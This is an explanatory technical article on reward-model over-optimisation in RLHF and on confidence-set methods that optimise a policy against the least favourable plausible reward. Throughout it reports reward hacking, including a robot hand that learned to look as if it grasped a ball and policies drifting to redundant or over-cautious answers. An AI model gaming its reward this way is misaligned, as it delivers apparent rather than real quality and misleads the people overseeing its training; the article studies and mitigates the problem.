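# Reward-model confidence sets in online RLHF: optimising a policy against every reward the preference data allow

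## Why does a policy exploit the reward model it is trained on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Labellers read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such comparisons so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that rely on RLHF.

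A language model trained hard enough against a reward model can earn very high scores while its answers stay the same or get worse. This well-known weakness arises because the reward model is only an estimate from a finite number of comparisons. One remedy is to keep every reward model that is plausible given the comparisons, and train the language model to do well under the least favourable of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the ordinary method fails.

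### From comparisons to a trained policy

Theorists call the language model a policy and write it as $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of responses, and labellers choose the better one in each pair.

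Turning those choices into scores requires an assumption about where preferences come from. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

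If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of preferring the better response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward.

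The reward model $r$ is typically the supervised network with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. The result is the maximum-likelihood reward, $\hat r$.

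The last phase trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the supervised model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's own responses, and it measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is meant to keep the policy to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and updates the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

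This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by an exponential in its learned reward. With $\beta=1$, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$ the same point multiplies them by about 22,000, and any mistake in $\hat r$ goes through the same exponential.

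Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round this. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels in the difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

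$$-\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The policy implies a reward, and the same preference comparisons have to determine it.

### Selection finds the errors

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Many authors call it reward hacking.

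No malice or cleverness on the policy's part is necessary for it. Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. A response can score highly because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive, and training pushes up both sorts alike. So the responses that training favours have errors above the average, even if the errors over all responses average out to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. With both centred on zero, a response with learned reward $\hat r$ has an expected true reward of

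$$\hat r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If errors vary as much as rewards do, half of every apparent gain is real.

In this simple case, half of each gain in the score is real, so the true reward keeps rising indefinitely, only more slowly than the score. It will fall only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves, and the way developers collect comparisons makes that likely. Labellers saw responses from the supervised model, so the data are dense around what that model usually writes and sparse elsewhere. If longer answers were better throughout the compared range, a reward model can fit that pattern perfectly and still extend it to lengths where it no longer holds. Training will then move the policy to those lengths. Miao and colleagues list excessive redundancy and over-cautious answers among the results seen in practice.

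*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no prompt and three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data consist of one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$, and any policy with $\pi(b)=0$ and some weight on $a$ minimises it. Putting all the probability on $a$ is therefore optimal, but so is splitting it evenly between $a$ and $c$, although $c$ is the worst response. Under the even split, the implied reward of $c$ is higher than that of $a$, because the probability of $c$ has risen fivefold from the reference and that of $a$ has risen only slightly. The data don't rule this out, because the only comparison did not include $c$.

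*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. The usual test for overfitting uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. But training a policy changes which responses the reward model scores, so a reward model with excellent accuracy on held-out comparisons may still be wrong about the responses the policy ends up giving.

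### Measuring it with a gold reward

Measuring the true reward with people is expensive, since each point on a training curve needs many new judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, an approach that much later work copied. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. On the rest they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's gold score.

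They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the small model scores highest. In both cases the learned score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

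where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola with its top at $d=a/2b$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and comes down more gently. These formulas are fits to data, with no derivation behind them, but one of them passed a real test: the team settled on the best-of-$n$ form from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

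Larger reward models had smaller $b$, so their curves turned down later. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than roughly 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data made a difference, but going over the same data four times did not.

One example from the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which had a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a learned score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At $n=30{,}000$, the selected answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for individual prompts are noisy, and the gold model is evidently also an imperfect judge of riddles.

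In these runs, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Huang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the KL divergence grows too slowly to reflect how unreliable the reward model has become, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million tries and the trained policy gives it half the time, the KL divergence is a little over 6, about the same as for best-of-1,000 sampling. Yet a million responses sampled from the reference policy for that prompt would contain this one only once on average, so the comparisons probably provide no information about it.

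*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already shown the effect with real labellers. Optimisation at first improved the summaries by human judgement, but with further optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with what people preferred. Dropping the explicit reward model does not prevent the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar degradation in DPO and related methods.

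These experiments used models that are now old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. That peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ increases five-hundredfold. For their smallest reward model, $\log M$ fits practically as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

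Their explanation is again selection. If responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, $M$ comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, at most $2M$, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected maximum of $m$ such draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. Moving further from the reference policy than the data can guide it brings no gain, which suggests letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as $\log M$. The independence assumption is crude, because real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. The experiments also involved neither human labels nor actual policy training.

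The rise and fall is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant misscores every response but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The harm depends on which responses the errors affect. In the analysis of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL, while errors among the top responses make the win rate collapse as KL grows.

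### Fixed data and fresh data

If the problem arises where comparisons are few, collecting more of them there can help. Most of the work above is offline, meaning that the comparisons are collected before policy training starts and any gaps in them remain. In online RLHF, developers collect new comparisons during training, on responses from the current policy, and refit the reward model. A response with an inflated score then tends to appear in the next batch, where labellers can reject it.

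Gao and colleagues estimated from their own formula that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, provided that the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in later work on repeated retraining, where fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but each further iteration gains less.

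Online collection requires labelling in every round, and it does not determine which responses labellers should compare. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) presents PbPO, a method that gathers new comparisons each round and trains the policy against the least favourable reward model that still fits them.

### Too little data, or the wrong model

A learned reward can be wrong because of statistical error or misspecification, and the two need different remedies. Statistical error comes from having too few comparisons. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, a few dozen comparisons involving $c$ would correct it. Misspecification means that no reward model in the chosen class matches what people want, or that the labels do not express what they want. More data of the same kind then only makes the developers more certain of a wrong answer.

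*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through an example of reward misspecification with no sampling error. A model gives three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, and the rare third output has enough of that feature to get the highest reward. The reward looks fine on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. But the KL-regularised formula makes the worst output more likely than the best once $\beta$ drops below about a third of the reward gap between them.

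Labels can also fail to reflect the intention behind them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiment could not detect such a fault, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment also did not isolate statistical error, because the learned reward models were all smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains this choice as a way to imitate human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture. It is therefore hard to say how much of the measured decline came from scarce data and how much from limited model capacity.

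Confidence sets keep every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. They address statistical error by representing what the data leave undecided among the reward models in the class. Jia's guarantees therefore assume realisability, meaning that the true reward belongs to that class.

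## Which reward models do the preference data leave plausible?

Building a confidence set requires a measure of how well a reward model fits the preference data and a limit on how far its fit may fall below the best. The usual measure is the likelihood, the probability that a reward model gives to the labellers' choices. Reward-model training already maximises this probability.

### The likelihood set

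Write $o_s$ for the labeller's choice in comparison $s$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model $r$ gives that choice a probability $P_r(o_s)$, and its log-likelihood after $k$ comparisons is

$$\ell_k(r)=\sum_{s=1}^{k}\log P_r(o_s).$$

Jia defines the confidence set as

$$\mathcal R_k=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \ell_k(r)\ \ge\ \max_{r'\in\mathcal G}\ell_k(r')-\zeta_k\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of reward models under consideration and $\zeta_k$ is the radius. A model on the edge of the set makes the observed choices $e^{\zeta_k}$ times less probable than the best fit does. With a radius of zero, only the maximum-likelihood reward remains. With a large enough radius the set is the whole class, and the comparisons rule out nothing.

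Take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and C beats A in 2 of 3. Nobody compares B with C. If $g$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the log-likelihood of the first hundred comparisons is

$$70\log\sigma(g)+30\log\sigma(-g).$$

The log-likelihood peaks at −61.09 when $g=\log(70/30)\approx 0.85$, where the model predicts the observed 70%. If we allow a drop of 1.92, chosen for illustration, the plausible gaps are those with a log-likelihood above −63.01, which run from 0.43 to 1.29. These gaps correspond to a 61% to 78% chance that A beats B.

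For C minus A, the same calculation gives a peak at $\log 2\approx 0.69$ and an interval from −1.65 to 3.76, so C's chance of beating A could be anywhere from 16% to 98%. The best-fitting reward model ranks C first, but three comparisons are also compatible with C being clearly worse than A.

The figure of 1.92 is a large-sample convention. It is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and it gives an interval that contains the true value about 95% of the time when a single gap is estimated from plenty of data. Three comparisons are too few to rely on that coverage, and the convention also assumes that earlier results did not influence the choice of comparisons. The radius in Jia's theorem is much larger.

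The two intervals share one limit: a reward model's log-likelihood, summed over all the comparisons, can fall at most 1.92 below the maximum. A model that sets C minus A to −1.65 reaches that limit, so it must set A minus B to the best-fitting value, 0.85. For C minus B, the pair that nobody compared, adding the ends of the two intervals would therefore give too wide a range, −1.22 to 5.05, when the set only allows about −0.84 to 4.63.

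If C had won all three comparisons, there would be no best fit, because the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew. The interval would start at 0.11 and have no upper limit. Theorists therefore bound the size of the reward parameters by $B$, which also appears in the radius.

### Comparisons determine only differences

Preference probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding the same constant to all the rewards of a model in the set gives another model that fits the data equally well. A, B and C have three rewards, but the data can constrain only two independent gaps between them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes the ambiguity by requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero.

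They also point out that, when each response has its own parameter, the comparisons form a graph in which a line joins each compared pair. If the graph is connected, the data provide information about the reward gap between any two responses, including B and C, which are joined through A. If the graph is in separate pieces, the reward gap between responses in different pieces can take any value the class permits.

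Shifts raise or lower every policy's value equally, so they don't affect which policy is best, but they can make a worst-case calculation useless. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The first feature is the same for both responses and cancels in every comparison, so its weight stays unknown however many labels are collected. Only the bound on the parameters limits the uncertainty about either response's own reward, while the uncertainty about the difference between them shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed reference vector from the features before looking for the worst case. PbPO subtracts the value of a baseline policy for a similar reason.

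### An ellipsoid for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues describe the plausible rewards in another way. They assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, in which $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features. For a language model, $\phi$ would typically be what remains of the pretrained network after removing its last layer. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and define

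$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

This matrix records which directions the $n$ comparisons have tested. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\ \le\ C^2\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, $\lambda$ is a small regularisation constant, $C$ is an unspecified universal constant, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps the class allows. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions that more comparisons tested.

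A second-order expansion connects the two sets. The log-likelihood is flat at its peak, so near $\hat\theta$ the loss comes from the curvature alone:

$$\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta)\ \approx\ \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Big[\sum_{i}\sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top\Big](\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Requiring this loss to be at most $\zeta$ gives an ellipsoid. Its matrix is $n\Sigma$ with each comparison weighted by $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function at the fitted gap. The slope is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and smaller for lopsided pairs, whose nearly certain outcomes give less information about the size of the gap.

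The slope always lies between $\gamma$ and 0.25, which limits how much the two shapes can differ. If the best fit isn't on the boundary of the class, the likelihood set contains every permitted $\theta$ in the inner ellipsoid $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)\le 8\zeta/n$ and none outside the outer ellipsoid, where the bound is $2\zeta/(\gamma n)$ instead. The outer ellipsoid is about 2.4 times as wide as the inner one if reward gaps can reach 3, and about 6 times as wide if they can reach 5.

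In the example, the approximation is accurate where data are plentiful. For A minus B the curvature is $100\times0.7\times0.3=21$, so the approximate interval is $0.85\pm\sqrt{2\times1.92/21}$, or 0.42 to 1.27, against the exact 0.43 to 1.29. For C minus A the curvature is only 0.67, and the approximation gives −1.71 to 3.09, whereas the exact interval extends to 3.76. The likelihood falls off slowly on that side because only one result in the data is surprising under a reward model that rates C far above A. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) also shows likelihood sets that are not ellipsoidal.

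So the two sets nearly coincide except for poorly tested reward differences, the ones that over-optimisation exploits. The ellipsoid is easier to compute with, and its worst case has a formula. The likelihood set needs no features and can be defined for any reward model with a likelihood, but it is hard to search when the reward model is a neural network.

### Keeping the true reward in the set

The guarantees require a radius large enough to keep the true reward in the set. Online collection complicates this because standard confidence intervals assume that the comparisons are independent. The policy that writes the responses in one round was trained on labels from earlier rounds, so the comparisons depend on each other.

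Likelihood ratios get round the problem. Fix some rival reward model $r$ in advance and follow the ratio

$$M_k=\prod_{s=1}^k\frac{P_r(o_s)}{P_{r^*}(o_s)},$$

which is large when the rival has predicted the labels better than the true reward $r^*$. Suppose that the first response in the next pair has a true chance of 0.7 of winning, and that the rival puts the chance at 0.5. With probability 0.7 the ratio gets multiplied by $0.5/0.7\approx0.71$, and with probability 0.3 by $0.5/0.3\approx1.67$. The average multiplier is exactly 1. That is true of every pair, because the true probabilities cancel:

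$$\sum_{o}P_{r^*}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^*}(o)}=\sum_o P_r(o)=1.$$

$M_k$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. This holds however the pair was chosen, as long as the choice came before the label. Since $M_k$ starts at 1, its mean stays at 1. It is also non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The log-likelihood of a rival fixed in advance therefore exceeds that of the true reward by $\log(1/\delta)$ or more with probability at most $\delta$.

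Training chooses the maximum-likelihood reward to fit these same labels, so it is not fixed in advance. Jia handles this by covering the class with at most $(1+4Bk)^d$ representative models, spaced so finely that replacing any reward model with its representative changes the total log-likelihood by at most a constant. A union bound over the representatives, which adds up their failure probabilities, loosens the guarantee by the logarithm of their number, roughly $d\log(Bk)$. A second union bound covers the rounds. Round $k$ gets a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$, and these sum to at most $\delta$ however many rounds there are.

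The result is a radius of order

$$\zeta_k=O\big(d\log(Bk/\delta)\big),$$

with which the true reward lies in the set in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. This assumes realisability and the Bradley-Terry model. Jia also treats token-level rewards, which score each of a response's $H$ tokens and add up the scores. Each position then has its own $d$ parameters, and the radius grows to order $dH\log(Bk\sqrt H/\delta)$. For responses of 500 tokens, that is more than 500 times larger.

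### How large the radius is in practice

Jia's theorem leaves the constant in front of $d\log(Bk/\delta)$ unspecified. If it is 1, with $B=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the example's $d=2$ gaps and $k=103$ comparisons give a radius of about 18.5, nearly ten times the conventional 1.92. The interval for A minus B becomes −0.41 to 2.35, which includes 0, so even 70 wins in 100 would not show which response is better. If features have length at most 1, no gap can exceed $2B=10$ in size, and every value of C minus A up to that limit stays in the set.

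For a language model, the formula gives a far larger radius. Jia's reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen LLaMA 2 network with 7 billion parameters, which supplies 4,096 features. The main experiments run 300 episodes with 32 comparisons each, 9,600 in all. With the constant and $B$ both set to 1, the radius would be about 50,000. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts each label with probability one half, so over 9,600 labels its log-likelihood is at most $9{,}600\times\log 2\approx6{,}650$ below that of the best fit. The set would therefore include it. The theorem's radius would exclude such a model only if the constant were below about 0.13. The experiments don't use this radius, because they replace the set with a penalty on poor fit.

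The looseness comes largely from covering the whole class in advance. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid the cover with an idea from sequential testing that goes back to the 1940s. Instead of comparing each candidate with the best fit in hindsight, they compare it with a running estimate, which has to predict every label from earlier data only. Their set contains each $\theta$ for which

$$\prod_{s=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\hat\theta_s}(o_s)}{P_\theta(o_s)}\le\frac1\delta ,$$

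where $\hat\theta_s$ is the estimate before label $s$ arrives. At the true parameters this product is a martingale, by the same cancellation as before. Ville's inequality, a stronger relative of Markov's, says that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. One inequality covers all rounds at once, with no union bound and no unknown constant.

In the example, Laplace's rule gives a simple running estimate of a response's chance of winning, (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2). Over the 103 labels, its predictions score 2.75 below the best fit. Adding $\log 20$, just under 3, for a failure probability of 5% gives an effective radius of 5.74.

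| Basis of the radius | ζ | A minus B | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample convention | 1.92 | 0.43 to 1.29 | −1.65 to 3.76 |
| Running estimate, valid in all rounds | 5.74 | 0.14 to 1.63 | −3.79 to 7.65 |
| Jia's formula, constant set to 1 | 18.5 | −0.41 to 2.35 | −10 to 10 |

The confidence set in the middle row keeps a rigorous guarantee under adaptive collection and still shows that A is better than B. The number of parameters still matters, because a running estimate with many parameters predicts badly at first and every bad prediction widens the set. But the amount of widening depends on how the predictions actually turned out, whereas the covering argument allows for the worst case. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the resulting sets are close to the smallest possible in the worst case for generalised linear models, a family that includes Bradley-Terry with linear rewards.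 They tested the sets on bandit problems and survival analysis, not on language models.

### An error bound from the fitted parameters

The cover and the ellipsoid's radius both depend on the size of the reward class. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for a bound that developers could calculate from the comparisons and the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ and that also holds for nonlinear reward models.

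They replace the feature differences with gradients. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the matrix $\Sigma$ from before, with $z_i$ now the gradient of the fitted reward gap with respect to the parameters, and let $\hat\alpha$ be its smallest eigenvalue, which measures how well the data inform the least tested direction. For linear rewards and $\lambda=0$, their bound says that with probability $1-\delta$

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\hat\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\ \le\ \frac{b_1}{s\sqrt{\hat\alpha}}\sqrt{\frac{8d\log(2d/\delta)}{n}},$$

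where $b_1$ limits the size of the reward's gradient and $s$ is the smallest logistic slope in the class. The left side is the typical error in the reward gap over the compared pairs. A nonlinear reward model adds terms for its curvature, and the bound then holds only once $n$ is large enough and the parameter space small enough.

The new bound improves on the earlier one by Zhu and colleagues mainly for nonlinear rewards, where it goes to zero as comparisons accumulate and the earlier bound kept a constant error. The proof again expands the log-likelihood to second order. For a nonlinear reward, the curvature includes an additional term that multiplies the reward model's second derivatives by the errors in predicting the labels. Chen and colleagues show that this term fades because those errors average to zero at the true parameters, whereas the older proof bounded it by a constant. For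 linear rewards, the two bounds have the same rate if $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as Zhu and colleagues had already suggested. Chen and colleagues claim an improvement there too, because the older bound contains the term $\lambda B^2$, but their comparison assumes a fixed $\lambda$.

The bound is computable but weak. It still contains limits on the gradient, the curvature and the logistic slope over the whole class. Because $\hat\alpha$ is at most $4b_1^2/d$ and $s$ is at most 0.25, the right side is at least $2d\sqrt{8\log(2d/\delta)/n}$. Chen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 parameters and 100 initial comparisons. With those numbers and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the typical error in a reward gap is at least 135. For comparison, a gap of 3 means a 95% preference. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 1.8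 million comparisons.

If the reward model has more trainable parameters than there are comparisons, $\hat\alpha$ is zero and the bound is uninformative. Chen and colleagues illustrate a zero eigenvalue with four responses whose rewards depend on three parameters. Half the comparisons give information about the first parameter and half about the second, so changing the third does not affect the fit. The reward of the one response that depends on the third parameter is therefore unknown, whatever radius is chosen.

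The bound is more useful as a guide to which comparisons to collect, since it suggests choosing pairs that raise $\hat\alpha$. In the robot experiment, the reward model agreed with 73.4% of the preferences after its initial training. Agreement rose to 77.4% with 50 more trajectories chosen at random, and to 96.4% with 50 chosen by the eigenvalue rule instead. The experiment covers only one small simulated task, with noise-free feedback from a known reward. The theorem also assumes independent comparisons, so it does not strictly cover data chosen by the rule. The likelihood sets of Jia and of Emmenegger and colleagues do allow for such selection.

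## What does optimising for the worst plausible reward achieve?

With a confidence set, training no longer has a single score to maximise. For a reward model $r$, let $V_r(\pi)$ be the average reward of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $\pi_b$ be a fixed baseline policy. The worst-case objective chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)\big].$$

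The bracketed term is the policy's gain over the baseline according to $r$. The inner minimum is the policy's smallest gain under any reward model in the set, and the outer maximum is taken over policies to make that smallest gain as large as possible. Jia solves this problem in every round of PbPO. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) studied it earlier, in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for comparisons collected in advance. The objective has no KL penalty here, though Liu and colleagues add one when they turn it into a training loss.

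Subtracting the baseline's value cancels any constant added to all the rewards. The comparisons cannot determine this constant, so without the subtraction the inner minimum could make every policy look bad by lowering it.

### A, B and C again

In the earlier example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat A in 2 of 3. Suppose the baseline always answers B and the radius is 1.92. The fitted rewards relative to B are 0.85 for A and 1.54 for C, so a greedy method, which maximises the fitted reward, answers C. The lowest gains over B in the confidence set are 0.43 for A and −0.84 for C, so the worst-case objective is higher for A than for C.

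A policy can also randomise. Suppose it answers C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. If $g$ is the reward of A minus B and $h$ the reward of C minus A, its gain over B is $g+ph$. In the quadratic approximation, where the curvatures for $g$ and $h$ are 21 and 0.67, the smallest gain in the set is

$$0.85+0.69\,p-\sqrt{2\times1.92\left(\frac{1}{21}+\frac{p^2}{0.67}\right)}.$$

This is largest at $p\approx5.4\%$, where it equals 0.44, compared with 0.42 for always answering A. The exact likelihood set gives almost the same result, with 5.6% on C raising the smallest gain from 0.43 to 0.45.

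A cautious policy still gives C some probability. The reward model least favourable to always answering A uses the whole permitted loss of fit to lower A relative to B. It leaves C's reward minus A's at the best-fitting value of 0.69, so C is better than A even under that model, and giving C a small probability $p$ helps. The added uncertainty lowers the worst-case reward only slightly at first, because it enters the square root as $p^2$, while the benefit grows in proportion to $p$. As $p$ rises, the least favourable reward model starts to lower C as well. The mix is best when that model gives A and C equal reward, since shifting probability between them then changes nothing.

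### Choosing the baseline

The baseline's gain over itself is zero under every reward model, so the best worst-case gain cannot be negative. Zhan and colleagues point out that the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline if the true reward is in the set. A policy has a positive worst-case gain only if it scores higher than the baseline under every reward model in the set.

This protection helps little if the baseline is poor. Suppose the baseline in the example always answered C. The set allows C to be better than A by up to 3.76 and than B by up to 4.63, so no move away from C is safe, and the policy would keep answering C based on three comparisons. With A as the baseline, it would keep answering A.

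The usual advice is to choose a baseline that the comparisons cover well. Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that generated one of the two responses in each comparison. Liu and colleagues use the responses that labellers preferred. In the example, that baseline is 69% A, 29% B and 2% C, and the worst-case policy would answer A, with about 3.6% probability on C, which is close to its choice when the baseline is B. Zhu and colleagues, who subtract a reference feature vector, suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

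Jia uses the previous round's policy as the baseline and samples one of the responses in each new comparison from it, so the data always include some of the baseline's responses. If the true reward stays in the confidence set and the optimisation is exact, no round makes the policy worse.

### The three-line argument

The main guarantee compares the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ with any competitor $\pi$. Write $G_r(\pi)$ for the gain over the baseline under $r$, and use a star for the true reward. If the true reward is in the set, then

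$$\begin{aligned}
V_*(\pi)-V_*(\hat\pi)&=G_*(\pi)-G_*(\hat\pi)\\
&\le G_*(\pi)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}G_r(\hat\pi)\\
&\le G_*(\pi)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}G_r(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the baseline's value cancels. The second line holds because the true reward is one of the candidates in the minimum, so the true gain of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case gain. The third line holds because $\hat\pi$ has the largest worst-case gain of all policies.

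The remaining bound is the error of one plausible reward model on the competitor's responses, measured relative to the baseline. Errors on the chosen policy's responses do not add to it, however unusual those responses are.

The same steps for the greedy policy $\pi_g$, which maximises the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, give

$$V_*(\pi)-V_*(\pi_g)\le\big[G_*(\pi)-G_{\hat r}(\pi)\big]+\big[G_{\hat r}(\pi_g)-G_*(\pi_g)\big].$$

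The last bracket is the amount by which the fitted reward overrates the greedy policy's responses. Training selects responses for high fitted reward, so it tends to make this bracket large. If the comparisons covered every policy well, the bracket would be small anyway and the two methods would have similar guarantees.

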